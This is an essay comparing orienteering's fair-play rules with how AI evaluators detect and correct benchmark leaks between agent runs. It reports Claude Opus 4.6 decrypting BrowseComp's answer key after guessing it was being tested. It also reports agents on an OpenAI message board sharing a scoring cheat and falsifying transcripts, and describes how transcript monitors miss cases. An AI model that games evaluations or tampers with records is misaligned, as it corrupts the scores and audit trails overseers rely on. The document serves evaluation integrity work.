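| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |

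MedMCQA takes its questions from Indian medical entrance exams, which exam-preparation sites and forums copy widely. Newer benchmarks leaked less, but none was free of leaks.

Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on the HLE questions. That figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which no suspicious address appeared (20.8%). The gap is weak evidence of a 4-point inflation because the agent found explicit answers to only three questions, which could add at most 2 points, and the two sets may differ in difficulty. On MedMCQA, the same comparison suggests that contamination lowered the score, although that benchmark leaked most.

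On MedMCQA, the agent got about 95% of questions right when it found an explicit answer online and about 85% right otherwise. If both groups of questions were equally hard, the leaked answers added about 2.5 points to the overall score, so most of the 15-point gain from searching must have come from something else.

Finding the question without its answer did not consistently help the agent, but on most of the benchmarks it made the agent more likely to find the answer later. When the agent did find the answer, its accuracy usually rose immediately. On MedQA, the agent had the correct answer at 8% of the steps where a leak occurred and at 90% of the steps that followed. The true jump was probably smaller, because the researchers counted a step as wrong if the agent had not yet offered an answer.

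A high leak rate does not always mean a much higher score. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. The score without search is better evidence of its medical knowledge.

### The BrowseComp case

Han and colleagues recommended testing search agents on benchmarks designed for searching, such as BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. BrowseComp's makers encrypted the published answers, but the decryption code was also public.

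Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports BrowseComp scores for a single agent and for a multi-agent set-up, in which a coordinating agent with no tools of its own divided the work among subagents that could search the web, open pages and run code. Anthropic revised both scores in March 2026, after improved detection software found solutions that the original checks had missed. Eleven answers from the multi-agent set-up were flagged. In two of them, the model had worked out which test it was taking, while in the other nine it used leaked benchmark material without identifying the test.

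The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes the two runs. The model began with ordinary searches, and in one case processed about 30 million tokens across dozens of platforms and twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it began to treat the question as a possible test item because it was so oddly specific. It ruled out the GAIA benchmark after checking 122 of its questions, and eventually sent subagents to look for BrowseComp and its decryption method.

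The model found the decryption method and key in public code and wrote its own program to use them. Its web tool could not read the encrypted file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face and decrypted the answers to all 1,266 questions. In one run it confirmed the answer with a normal web search before submitting it, while in the other it submitted the decrypted answer directly.

The model tried the same strategy on 16 other questions and failed, for example because a site required a login. In four cases, the model abandoned the original search to look for the benchmark and never gave a usable answer. An evaluator who checked only the correct answers would have missed these attempts.

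Anthropic did not classify this as a safety failure, because nobody had told the model to limit its search. Similarly, an orienteering organiser could hardly penalise a runner for noticing flattened grass. The score still has to change, because decrypting an answer does not show skill at finding obscure facts.

For the multi-agent set-up, Anthropic extended its blocklist, a list of web addresses that the agents may not open, and reran the 11 questions. The model got 8 of them right without the leaked material, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the single-agent set-up, the software flagged three answers. Anthropic marked these wrong without rerunning the questions, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

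The two scores fell by the same amount only because Anthropic treated the set-ups differently. If it had marked all 11 multi-agent answers wrong, the multi-agent score would have been 85.94%, and its lead over the single agent would have shrunk from 2.84 to 2.21 percentage points. Rerunning the questions is fairer than marking the answers wrong, because a model that finds a leaked answer might also have solved the problem without it.

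Answers were flagged on 11 questions (0.87%) in the multi-agent set-up and 3 (0.24%) in the single-agent one. The Decoder presents these percentages as the rates at which the model tried to identify the test, but the model tried to do so on 18 questions, or 1.4% of the total.

The evidence that a team of agents finds more leaked material than a single agent is weak, though a team may well do so because it makes more searches. If both set-ups had the same rate, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 about 6% of the time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model, reports a much smaller difference, with 11 flagged answers from the multi-agent set-up and 9 from the single agent. Sonnet got only 5 of its 11 right on the second attempt.

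### Search queries that become web pages

In its blog post on the BrowseComp case, Anthropic also described a leak that can happen without a copy of the benchmark. Some shopping and other commercial sites automatically turn each search query into a permanent page, with the query in its address, which search engines can then list. An agent that types a guess into such a site therefore publishes the guess, and a later agent working on the same question may find it. One agent correctly concluded that it was seeing earlier agents' queries and that the pages held nothing relevant to the question.

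These pages are the closest match to a trampled path because they are a by-product of ordinary searching, whereas the agents on OpenAI's package service left messages for one another on purpose. The pages show where agents in earlier runs looked, which may be the wrong place.

A query page can show a later run how an earlier one divided up a question and which names or dates it tried. But wrong guesses probably outnumber right ones, because a run that finds the answer quickly makes few searches, while one that struggles may make hundreds. The page doesn't show which guesses were right. It might be more useful as a clue that the question is part of a test, which could prompt the later run to look for the answer key.

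In an online discussion of Anthropic's post, a commentator compared the pages to the scent trails ants lay for one another and argued that the pages would build up. Each evaluation adds more of them, and agents that face the same question tend to phrase their searches alike, so the new pages appear where later agents will look.

This is plausible, since the chance of finding a trace rises with the number of earlier runs, as it does in storage that nobody clears. But Anthropic observed only that such pages exist and that agents came across them. There is no published evidence that the pages are accumulating or that agents that find them do better. Websites may delete the pages, and search engines may stop listing them.

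Traces left in the forest are less of a problem than traces left on the web. At most of the Australian control sites, the vegetation had recovered naturally after a year, and BAOC says it is unlikely ever to use the same spot for a control again. But evaluators reuse their questions and cannot delete pages from other people's websites.

An evaluator could measure the build-up by searching for query pages about each question before and after an evaluation. They should use a general search engine, because typing the question into the shopping sites would create more pages.

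### What the remedies cost in realism

A blocklist changes the web least. The one Anthropic used for HLE blocks any address that contains one of 27 patterns. Some patterns cover whole sites, including Hugging Face, Scale AI and several homework-help services. Others cover a single paper, a forum thread or a post on X. Blocking a whole site catches copies that nobody has found yet, but it removes legitimate material that a real user's agent could read. Blocking individual pages preserves more of the web but stops only known leaks.

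Anthropic therefore had another model read every HLE transcript, and people checked the ones it flagged. Improved software later found three cases that this process had missed, and the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%.

A blocklist filters by address, so a copy of the same text at a new address can get through. Han and colleagues recommend several layers of filtering, including a search of the retrieved text for the exact wording of benchmark questions. That search would catch many new copies with little loss of realism, but it would miss a paraphrase or an encrypted file like BrowseComp's.

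An evaluator could also exclude every page published after the benchmark. In principle, this removes all copies and query pages, since neither can exist before the questions do. But the agent then works with an outdated web, which matters much more for a question about current prices than for one about history.

A frozen copy of the web offers more control. The evaluator saves a large collection of pages, ideally before anyone publishes the questions, and gives every run the same read-only copy. No run can then leave a query page for the next to find. Wang and colleagues favour a shared, isolated collection because differences in score then reflect the models instead of their search engines.

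The loss of realism is much greater than with a blocklist. The agent cannot see recent news, use a live database or fill in a form. It may also fail because the evaluator did not save a page that the agent could have found on the real web. Working copies of websites, like those in WebArena, avoid some of these problems but are practical only for a few sites.

A limited collection of sources can still contain the answers. Valyu, a commercial research agent that appears to search mainly curated sources, found no leaked answers to 100 MedQA questions. Wang and colleagues also gave it 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark based on papers in the medical database PubMed, which Valyu can search. They found leaks on 65 or 78 questions (the paper gives both figures). But PubMedQA normally supplies the abstract of the relevant paper with each question, so an agent that finds the abstract is partly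 doing what the benchmark's designers intended.

Private questions don't make the test less realistic, because they leave the web unchanged. But an agent may type much of a private question into a search engine, and a shopping site may turn the query into a public page. An evaluator who wants to keep questions private for long should therefore use them with a frozen copy of the web. Wang and colleagues suggest that benchmark hosts require registration and forbid users to redistribute questions, but one user can easily defeat such restrictions, as the open copies of HLE and GPQA show.

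Disclosing search logs also leaves the test unchanged and lets outsiders check how an agent reached its answer. Wang and colleagues want providers to release the queries, web addresses and intermediate evidence, because the commercial agents they tested usually returned only a summary and a list of sources.

But a published log can itself leak the questions and answers. Han and colleagues warn of this and hid the answer in an example they printed, yet they released the complete logs of their experiments on Hugging Face. An evaluator can avoid the problem by showing the full logs to auditors in confidence and publishing them only after retiring the questions.

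## Giving each competitor a different course, and each run a different item

Organisers can't erase the tracks runners leave, and a start interval doesn't separate two runners who have already met. So they also use forking, which gives competitors different courses and makes a neighbour's route less useful to copy. Under the International Orienteering Federation's 2024 rules, breaking up groups is an important part of long-distance course planning. An evaluator can do something similar by changing the item between runs, so that a solution trace from an earlier run is less useful even if it leaks into a later one.

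### Butterflies and phi-loops

A butterfly consists of two loops that begin and end at the same control. Suppose Anna and Berit reach control C together. Anna's course is C–1–2–C–3–4–C, and Berit's is C–3–4–C–1–2–C, so both run the same legs in a different order. If they are equally fast, and the loop through 1 and 2 takes 4 minutes while the loop through 3 and 4 takes 5, both leave C after 9 minutes and are together again. They are still separated afterwards only if one is faster or makes a mistake while they are apart.

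A phi-loop looks like the Greek letter φ, a ring with a line through it. Both sides of the ring lead from control P to control Q, and the line leads back from Q to P. Anna runs P–1–2–Q–P–3–4–Q, and Berit runs P–3–4–Q–P–1–2–Q. The angles between legs are less sharp than in a butterfly, so approaching runners are less likely to see others leaving a control. The organiser can also have runners switch to a second map partway round, so they don't know in advance where their routes will differ.

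The IOF's *Рассев бабочки* (2019), Russian-language slides for event advisers, warns that runners easily figure out how a butterfly works and often end up together. It lists good separation as an advantage of phi-loops, but warns that overly short loops have the opposite effect and that either design splits only two runners. In the men's long-distance race at the 2009 world championships, the gold and bronze medallists ran together before, during and after the butterfly. With two versions and a two-minute interval, runners who start four minutes apart can have the same version.

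The rules allow different combinations of controls in individual races, but everyone must run the same overall course (16.7). The exception is a form of knock-out sprint in which each runner has 20 seconds to choose one of three maps. In relays, the combinations must differ between teams, but each team as a whole must cover the same course (16.6). Three runners can share out three branches in six ways, so a course for three-runner teams with three branches at each of four places has 6⁴ = 1,296 possible combinations. Organisers may have to use fewer if offset printing limits the course variations, and IOF's *Event Overview Tool* offers a spreadsheet for reducing the number.

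For a mass start, the organiser assigns the combinations to start numbers before the draw and keeps them secret until the last competitor has started (12.12). Otherwise a runner could find out which rivals had her version and follow only them.

### How well forking separates runners

Myrvold and colleagues found that runners in a pack usually pass each control within 12 seconds of one another. They concluded that a fork should separate two runners by 25 to 30 seconds, or the runners will soon regroup.

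Speed alone rarely opens such a gap. A runner who is 3% faster than another needs about 17 minutes of running to gain 30 seconds, which is a fifth of a long-distance race and half of a middle-distance one. Most butterflies have only six to eight short legs. At the 2006 world championships, officials insisted on butterflies that the planner had not wanted, so the planner made them so small that the lines between the controls were hardly visible on the map.

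The best runners also rarely make mistakes of 30 seconds or more. The top ten in 2006 made one about every seventeen legs. At that rate, a runner has a 30% chance of making at least one in a six-leg butterfly. If the two runners' mistakes are independent, exactly one of them will make such a mistake about 42% of the time, and that runner, who then comes out behind, may be the better navigator.

The table totals the review's counts of packs entering and leaving the forked sections of several championships and World Cup races. Partially forked loops have branches of unequal length, so runners who separate there have run different distances when they rejoin.

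| Method | Packs going in | Packs split | New packs formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies, 2004, 2006 and 2008 | 44 | 23 | 14 |
| Phi-loops, 2005 and 2008 | 23 | 12 | 4 |
| Partially forked loops, 2007 | 12 | 9 | 3 |

Butterflies and phi-loops each split about half the packs, but at least seven of the split packs re-formed within three controls. Packs also break up on ordinary legs, and the review generally found the loops no better at splitting packs than the rest of the course. The partially forked loops did better, but that result comes from only 12 packs.

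An analysis of the 2008 junior world championships gives better evidence, because it compares pairs of runners who had different versions of a phi-loop with pairs who had the same one. Among runners of similar strength, 70% of pairs split if their versions differed and 60% if they did not. Among runners of unequal strength, the figures were 71% and 35%. Forking is therefore much better at separating a weaker follower from a stronger runner than at separating two equals, and most packs at the top level consist of runners of similar strength.

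In the review's survey, national-team runners rated every kind of forking below a longer start interval. Some preferred phi-loops to butterflies, partly because phi-loops tend to be longer. Several thought more elaborate forking was good for relays but unfair in individual races, because controls that look equally difficult may not be.

Letting runners choose their own version has not solved the problem. World of O's *GPS Tracking from Runners Choice Test at Camp Norway* describes a race with three forks, each offering three options. The runners split up, but Olav Lundanes judged that the method was so far no better than butterfly loops. Runners could see which way those ahead had gone, and on one section the slowest option appeared to add more than 30 seconds.

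### Changing the item instead of its order

A butterfly, a set of loops that competitors run in different orders, can work because a runner ahead shows the way only to her own next control. In a benchmark, a stored answer stays attached to its question, so reordering the questions does little to stop a run from using it. Shuffling the options in a multiple-choice question makes a note that the answer is C useless, but not a note that gives the answer's wording. Paraphrase and translation are not enough either, according to a 2023 study by Yang and colleagues that *Agent Island* (2026) cites. To make a stored answer wrong, the evaluator has to change the problem so that its answer changes too.

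The simplest way to give each run a different item is to use a template. *InvestPhilBench* (2026), a benchmark about investment philosophies, describes replacing a question's names, numbers and dates while keeping its structure. For example, a template might ask for the cost of *n* pencils at *p* cents each from a named shop. With 50 possible values for each number, the template yields 2,500 variants, and a program can calculate every answer. Changing only the shop's name would make the question harder to find with an exact search but leave the answer the same.

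A program can also generate the whole problem. *QuickScope* (2026) uses three benchmarks of this kind, with 303, 4,440 and more than 2.3 million templates. The largest generates grids and problems about them, such as finding the shortest path across one. *EnigmaForge* (2026) creates story puzzles from seeds, numbers that determine what the generator produces, and proves that each puzzle has only one solution. Anyone who knows the seed for a coming run can generate its puzzle in advance, so the evaluator should choose the seed at random and keep it secret until the run starts, although *EnigmaForge* argues that nothing needs to stay secret because no puzzle is fixed.

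Newly generated items can still contain clues that help a model guess their content. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested new multiple-choice problems by hiding a wrong option and asking models to guess it. A model that has memorised a problem should often succeed. The new problems did well on this test, but the developers suspect that models guessed some hidden options from a pattern in the others.

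Another approach is to draw each run's items from a large pool. Suppose every run gets 25 items from a pool of 1,000 and leaves a trace of each. After 40 runs, any given item has a 64% chance of having been used. With a pool of 100,000, the chance is 1%, but few evaluators could afford to have people write that many items. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 448 questions of the science benchmark GPQA cost more than $120,000, or about $270 each. At that price, 100,000 items would cost about $27 million.

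### What happens to scores when items change

An early example uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced its fixed questions with many controlled variants to reduce the benefit of memorising the originals (*Measuring AI Reasoning*, 2026).

A lower score on the variants does not prove that the original questions had leaked, because the variants may be harder. Sun and colleagues therefore started with ten models that had passed three checks for contamination. They trained copies on the questions of five benchmarks and tested 20 ways of altering those questions, using two measures:

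- Fidelity is the share of questions on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the alteration.
- Resistance is the share of altered questions on which a model's result stays the same after it has trained on the originals.

An unaltered benchmark has perfect fidelity but may have poor resistance. Replacing mathematics questions with history questions could give high resistance but would destroy fidelity. The 20 methods ranged from reordering the options to having a model write new questions based on the old ones. None did well on both measures, and none had significantly better resistance than the unaltered questions across all five benchmarks.

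The experiment used small models of 3 to 34 billion parameters. Resistance is also a strict measure, because further training can change some of a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the leak. Still, the experiment shows that altering a question does not automatically make it safe.

More recent tests have found large drops. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports results on MaxxBench, for which Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the software benchmark DeepSWE.

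| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

These drops suggest that the models were overfitted to the familiar tasks. But the altered tasks may also be harder, and without a score from a model known to be uncontaminated, nobody can tell how much of each drop that explains. The two drops are similar, which fits either explanation.

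A leak can also lower the score on a variant. In a separate study of the benchmark Terminal-Bench, Schaeffer and Räuker found that in 23% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 stated rules that were in the hidden tests but not in its instructions. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept applying the old one. A runner makes the same mistake if she follows a rival to a control that isn't on her own course. The gap between the original and altered scores may therefore be larger than the amount the leak added to the original score.

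*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested for memorised text instead of comparing accuracy. The small model Falcon3-3B-Instruct scored 78.1% on the original GSM8K. Every model scored zero on a version with the same wording but redefined arithmetic operators. This is strong evidence that the models had memorised the original text and not the altered one, but it does not show whether remembering the original still helped them solve the altered problem.

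### Making different variants comparable

In a butterfly, every competitor runs both loops, so it matters little if one is harder. Giving competitors different controls is riskier. A Norwegian race in 2007 assigned different runners different controls within the same cluster, and runners who chose the wrong control had to run a penalty loop. In one cluster, 12 of the 45 runners looking for one control went wrong, while none of the 23 looking for another did. Myrvold and colleagues concluded that two of the five clusters they compared were clearly unfair.

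An evaluator can calculate how much uneven variants affect a comparison of two models. Let *s* be the standard deviation of item difficulty, measured as the variation in a model's chance of success from one variant to another. If each model gets *m* independently drawn variants, the average difficulty of each set has a standard deviation of *s*/√*m*. For two equally good models, the difference between their scores then has a standard deviation, from the draw alone, of:

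*s* × √(2/*m*)

With *s* = 0.10 and *m* = 25, this is about 2.8 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point would require 200 variants per model.

Giving both models the same variants removes this noise if the harder variants are harder by the same amount for both models. It does not remove the random variation between individual runs, which is often much larger. The table shows the total standard deviation of the difference, assuming 25 variants, an average success rate of 60% and independent runs marked as pass or fail.

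| Runs per variant | Separate variants | Shared variants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9 points | 13.6 points |
| 10 | 5.1 points | 4.3 points |
| 100 | 3.1 points | 1.4 points |

With one run per variant, giving both models the same variants hardly makes the comparison more precise, so the evaluator may as well draw separate variants and get the protection against leaks. Sharing variants helps much more if the evaluator repeats each one many times, but every repeat can leave a trace that helps the next run on that variant, whichever model makes it. Evaluators who want precise comparisons therefore depend most on good isolation between runs.

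Evaluators could imitate a butterfly by giving model A one set of variants and model B another, then swapping the sets. Both models would attempt every variant, so differences in difficulty between the sets would cancel out. But in the second round, each model would work on variants that the other had already attempted, and could benefit from anything it left behind. Orienteers have the same problem in the second loop of a butterfly, where others have already run over the same ground.

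A better compromise is to give every model one variant of each template, with different numbers for each model. Differences in difficulty between templates then cancel out, leaving only the smaller differences between variants of the same template. The evaluator can reduce these further by testing the variants on an older model first and discarding any that are unusually easy or hard. Statistical methods can also compare models that attempted different tasks. *Agent Island* points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from several benchmarks into a single scale. Such methods work only if enough models have attempted the same tasks to link the scores.

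### Shared methods and cheats that work on every item

Variants stop a run from copying an old answer, but not from copying the method. Multiplying the two numbers solves all 2,500 pencil questions. If one run saves a program that finds the shortest path across a grid, later runs can use it on every grid the benchmark generates. The number of different methods a benchmark requires is therefore a better measure of how well it resists leaks than the number of variants.

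Training can have the same effect without any stored program. *Measuring AI Reasoning* compares a model that has seen three GSM8K-style questions with one that has seen 10,000. The first may still have to reason through the next question, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern. To test for this, the evaluator has to hold back whole templates that require a different method, which takes much more work than changing the numbers in a question.

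A cheat that exploits the scoring program is worse, because it can give full marks on any variant. The agents on OpenAI's message board had worked out how their benchmark generated its secret strings, so new strings from the same generator would not have stopped them. Variants would have made it harder for the agents to team up on the same item, but they could still have shared the cheat. The evaluator can prevent this only by fixing the scoring program, for example by generating each secret string at random outside the sandbox.

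## Finding out afterwards whether isolation held

Any of these defences can fail without anyone noticing at the time, so organisers and evaluators also need to check the records afterwards. In orienteering, electronic punching produces split times, which show when each competitor reached each control, and satellite units track competitors' positions at major races. Rivals and spectators can usually see both, whereas evaluators seldom publish all their transcripts.

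### What split times can prove

Myrvold and colleagues used split times to measure how closely runners followed one another at each control. They counted two runners as a group if they were within 18 seconds of each other at three controls in a row, which adds a margin to the usual 12-second gap within a pack.

Two runners being close at a single control means little. In the championship races studied, with two-minute start intervals, 5–15% of control visits came within 12 seconds of another runner's. If runners arrived at random moments, one every two minutes on average, chance alone would produce about 10%.

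Being close together at even three controls in a row doesn't show that one runner followed the other. A runner who is 3% faster than another takes about 20 minutes to go from 18 seconds behind to 18 seconds ahead. On a 90-minute course with 28 legs, the two would count as a group at about six controls, although one was only overtaking the other. Runners can also arrive together after taking different routes. On one 720-metre leg at the World Games, two routes were up to 660 metres apart, yet the fastest runners on each had exactly the same time.

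Satellite tracks can rule out that kind of coincidence. IOF's *In depth with GPS-analysis* compares two runners' positions at three-second intervals, and a runner at forest pace covers about 10 metres in that time. But a track doesn't show whether the runner behind was reading her map or watching the runner ahead.

This is why the independence rule is hard to enforce. In October 2009, the IOF's rules commission wrote that it was difficult to disqualify anyone under the rule because two good runners near each other often both benefit. It left organisers to reduce the opportunities for this through start intervals and course planning. A few months later, the IOF moved a modified version of the rule from the fair play chapter to the definition of the sport. Seeking or accepting help remains an offence, but someone has to prove it. A breach of quarantine is much easier to prove. According to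 OL WM 2003's *Jury decision* (2003), when Valentin Novikov left the zone in 2003, the organisers had witnesses and a late signature, and had to arrange separate transport to the start for him.

### Disqualifying a runner or voiding a race

Under the International Orienteering Federation's 2024 rules, the organiser or jury may disqualify a competitor who breaks a rule or benefits from someone else breaking one (26.10). The organiser must void a race if circumstances have made it significantly unfair (26.13). The jury, which rules on protests, can overturn either decision. Under the IOF (2013) guidelines, jurors may interview competitors, visit the terrain and read data from electronic equipment, and they should write down their reasons.

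Many runners in a 2019 World Cup race in China crossed forbidden areas that were hard to read on the map, and the jury weighed how much this had helped them. IOF's *Jury ruling on the Swiss complaint against the disqualification of Daniel Hubmann* found that a strict reading of the rules would disqualify all but one athlete. The jury estimated that a forbidden route to one control had saved at most about 30 seconds, which did not affect the medals. It reinstated eight runners and let the race stand.

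Voiding a race also punishes people who did nothing wrong. Yannick Michiels lost what would have been the first win by a Belgian when a World Cup sprint was voided, reportedly because organisers had programmed some control units in the wrong mode, according to IOF's *World Cup Sprint declared void because of punching problem*. A jury at the 2014 European championships chose a gentler solution, voiding the middle-distance qualification races and letting everyone who had started them enter the final, according to Kocbach (2014), in *EOC Middle Qual*. It was a replacement jury, because two members of the original one had filed complaints.

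### Four checks on model runs

Evaluators can check for leaks in four main ways.

| Check | What a positive result can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Read transcripts and logs | What a run obtained, and from where | Answers learned in training, and missing or false entries |
| Search outputs for canary strings or unusual shared wording | Contact with marked material, or a common source | Paraphrased material |
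| Re-run items with a channel closed | How much that channel raised the score | Leaks through other channels |
| Compare early and late runs | A change in success over the evaluation | Leaks that help every run equally |

### Reading transcripts

A transcript can show more than a satellite track, because it records what the agent read. If an agent opens a page containing the answer and then submits that answer, it almost certainly got it from the page.

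The volume of transcripts makes this difficult. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts, and the institute's transcripts often run to dozens of pages. If these averaged 30 pages and one person read a page a minute, reading them all would take about 3,200 hours, or a year and a half of full-time work.

CAISI warns that reading a sample of transcripts is a poor way to find rare leaks. A reviewer who read 50 of o3's 498 SWE-bench Verified transcripts at random would have had only a 19% chance of seeing at least one of its two code lookups. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have had to read 387.

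CAISI therefore uses AI models as reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that the models score each transcript against a list of known kinds of cheating, with examples of what does and doesn't count and a category for anything else. People then confirmed every successful case that CAISI reported. This removes false alarms but does not find cases the models missed. To estimate how many were missed, people should also read a random sample of the transcripts that the models passed. If they found no cheating in 100 of these, the rate of cheating among all the passed transcripts could still be as high as 3%.

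AI reviewers can be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues report that, in the investigation of OpenAI's message board, one overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The choice of transcripts also matters. OpenAI first selected about 285 by searching for signs of the attack, and later supplied 1,196 found by searching for contact with the message board. An evaluator looking for leaks should likewise search for contact with the channel, because a run can benefit from leaked information without doing anything that looks like an attack.

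The records may be wrong. The small tests falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and the investigators looked for subtler tampering and found none, but could not rule it out. Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because containers had been reset. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked them against 20 exact ones. Without reliable times, it is hard to tell which of two runs learned from the other.

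The agents experimented with falsifying evidence because they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts. An audit that affects the score can therefore give agents a reason to tamper with the evidence. Evaluators should record each action and its time outside the sandbox, where agents cannot change the record, and compare transcripts with separate logs of network traffic.

### Searching for shared wording

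If a benchmark's canary string appears in a run's output, that suggests the model saw the benchmark either in training or during the run. To detect leaks between runs, the evaluator can put a different random string in each run's workspace. If run 12's string appears in run 30's output, material has passed from one to the other. Finding no match is weak evidence that isolation held, because an agent may use another run's solution without copying the string.

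Unusual wording shared between runs can reveal a leak that nobody planned for. On OpenAI's message board, agents called a run "poisoned" if it had already seen its secret string illegitimately. Runs would be unlikely to invent that usage independently. But runs of the same model often write alike, and all runs on an item read the same instructions, so shared wording can also appear without a leak. An evaluator should ignore phrases from the instructions and measure how often runs on fully separate machines produce the same wording.

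That background rate matters because the number of pairs to compare grows much faster than the number of runs. A hundred runs make 4,950 pairs. If one in a thousand pairs shares a suspicious phrase without any leak, the evaluator should expect about five false matches.

### Closing the channel and trying again

If a leak raised the score, the score should fall once the channel is closed. A common mistake is to re-run only the suspicious successes. Suppose a model solves an item 60% of the time without help, and the suspected channel made no difference. If the evaluator re-runs only the successful runs, about 40% will fail the second time by chance, which could look like evidence of a leak.

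For a fair test, the evaluator runs the same items again, both with the channel open and with it closed. Detecting a small effect takes many runs. The evaluator needs about 300 in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

Closing a channel can also remove something the agent legitimately needs. CAISI allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install software. If an evaluator disconnected them, some runs would fail because they lacked that software, and the leak would appear larger than it was. The evaluator should install the software beforehand in both conditions.

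### Testing whether later runs do better

If runs leave traces that build up in shared storage, later runs should succeed more often. To test for this, the evaluator runs everything in random order, so that a run's position does not depend on its model or settings, and then compares the success rates of early and late runs of the same item.

Suppose one model succeeds in four of its first ten runs and eight of its last ten. If order made no difference, the 12 successes would be spread at random over the 20 runs. The chance that eight or more would fall in the last ten is given by a one-sided Fisher exact test, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*:

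[C(10,8) × C(10,4) + C(10,9) × C(10,3) + C(10,10) × C(10,2)] / C(20,12) = 10,695 / 125,970 ≈ 0.085

A result this uneven would therefore occur about one time in twelve without any leak. The test is also likely to miss a real effect. If the true success rate rose from 40% to 80%, ten early and ten late runs would give a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold only about 42% of the time. An evaluator would need about 45 runs in total to raise that chance to 80%.

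A real leak may produce a smaller difference because it also helps some of the early runs. If 5% of runs leave a usable trace and the model's unaided success rate is 40%, the first ten runs would succeed about 52% of the time on average and the next ten about 71%.

Combining items makes the test much stronger. With 40 items and 20 runs of each, an average rise of 10 percentage points would be almost three times its standard error, even though no single item would show it clearly. Testing each item separately would be a mistake, because 100 tests at the 5% level could produce up to about five false alarms.

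Even when runs are in random order, scores can change over time because the provider updates its software or a crowded machine becomes less busy. To check for this, the evaluator can spread some fully isolated runs over the same period. If their scores rise too, a leak between runs is probably not the cause. A significant result also does not identify which runs had help, just as an average gain from running in packs does not show how much any one runner gained.

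The order test cannot detect a fixed public answer. If a walkthrough is online before the first run and stays there, run 1 can find it as easily as run 100. The success rates of early and late runs rise by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at zero. The same is true of answers in the training data or the task files. A flat result is therefore evidence against a build-up of helpful traces, but not against leaks in general.

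### What to do with an affected result

Suppose a model attempts 100 items once each and passes 62. An audit finds that the model had read leaked answers in five of the passing runs. The score then depends on how the evaluator treats those five.

| Treatment | Calculation | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the result unchanged | 62 / 100 | 62.0% |
| Exclude the five items | 57 / 95 | 60.0% |
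| Mark the five answers wrong | 57 / 100 | 57.0% |
| Re-run the five with the channel closed, and two pass | 59 / 100 | 59.0% |
| Void the evaluation | None | No score |

Excluding the items is fair if they are as difficult as the rest. But agents may look for leaks mainly when they are stuck, in which case exclusion removes hard items and raises the score. Exclusion also complicates comparisons unless the evaluator excludes the same items for every model. Marking the answers wrong assumes that the model would have failed all five, which is usually too harsh. If the audit found every leak, the score without leaks would have been between 57% and 62%.

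Re-running is usually the best choice when the evaluator can close the channel and the model is still available. The evaluator should re-run every affected item, including those the model failed, because leaked information can mislead a run as well as help it. Running each item several times reduces the influence of luck. Models being compared should receive the same treatment, which the two set-ups in Anthropic's BrowseComp correction did not.

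Voiding is appropriate when the evaluator cannot tell which runs had help, or when the possible error is large enough to change the conclusion. The Chinese race suggests checking whether the conclusion holds across the whole range of possible scores. If a model's score could be anywhere from 57% to 62%, the model still beats a rival with a sound score of 50%, but it may not beat one with 59%. The evaluator should set the rules for exclusion and voiding before seeing the scores, and the people who apply them should not know which model stands to benefit.

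Official guidance on reporting is still developing. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* calls for shared practices in transcript review, and CAISI wants evaluators to be able to say how models solved tasks as well as whether they did. CAISI's own report on cheating is a good example of disclosure because it gives the number of confirmed cases for each model and benchmark and states the limits of those counts.

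An evaluator who finds a leak should publish the original and corrected scores, the number of affected runs for each model, the channel, and how they handled the affected runs. They should also state what share of the transcripts people and AI reviewers read, and whether any records were missing. A report of "no leaks found" means little without these last two details. Similarly, in orienteering, the event adviser must report full details of all complaints and protests within four weeks (32.1).

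Competitors normally have only 15 minutes to make a complaint after the full results appear (27.5). Such a short limit would not suit AI evaluations, because better detection software may reveal leaks much later. CAISI found its cases in old logs that it had collected for other purposes. Evaluators should keep their logs for as long as people use the scores, and date each correction so that readers can tell which version they are citing.
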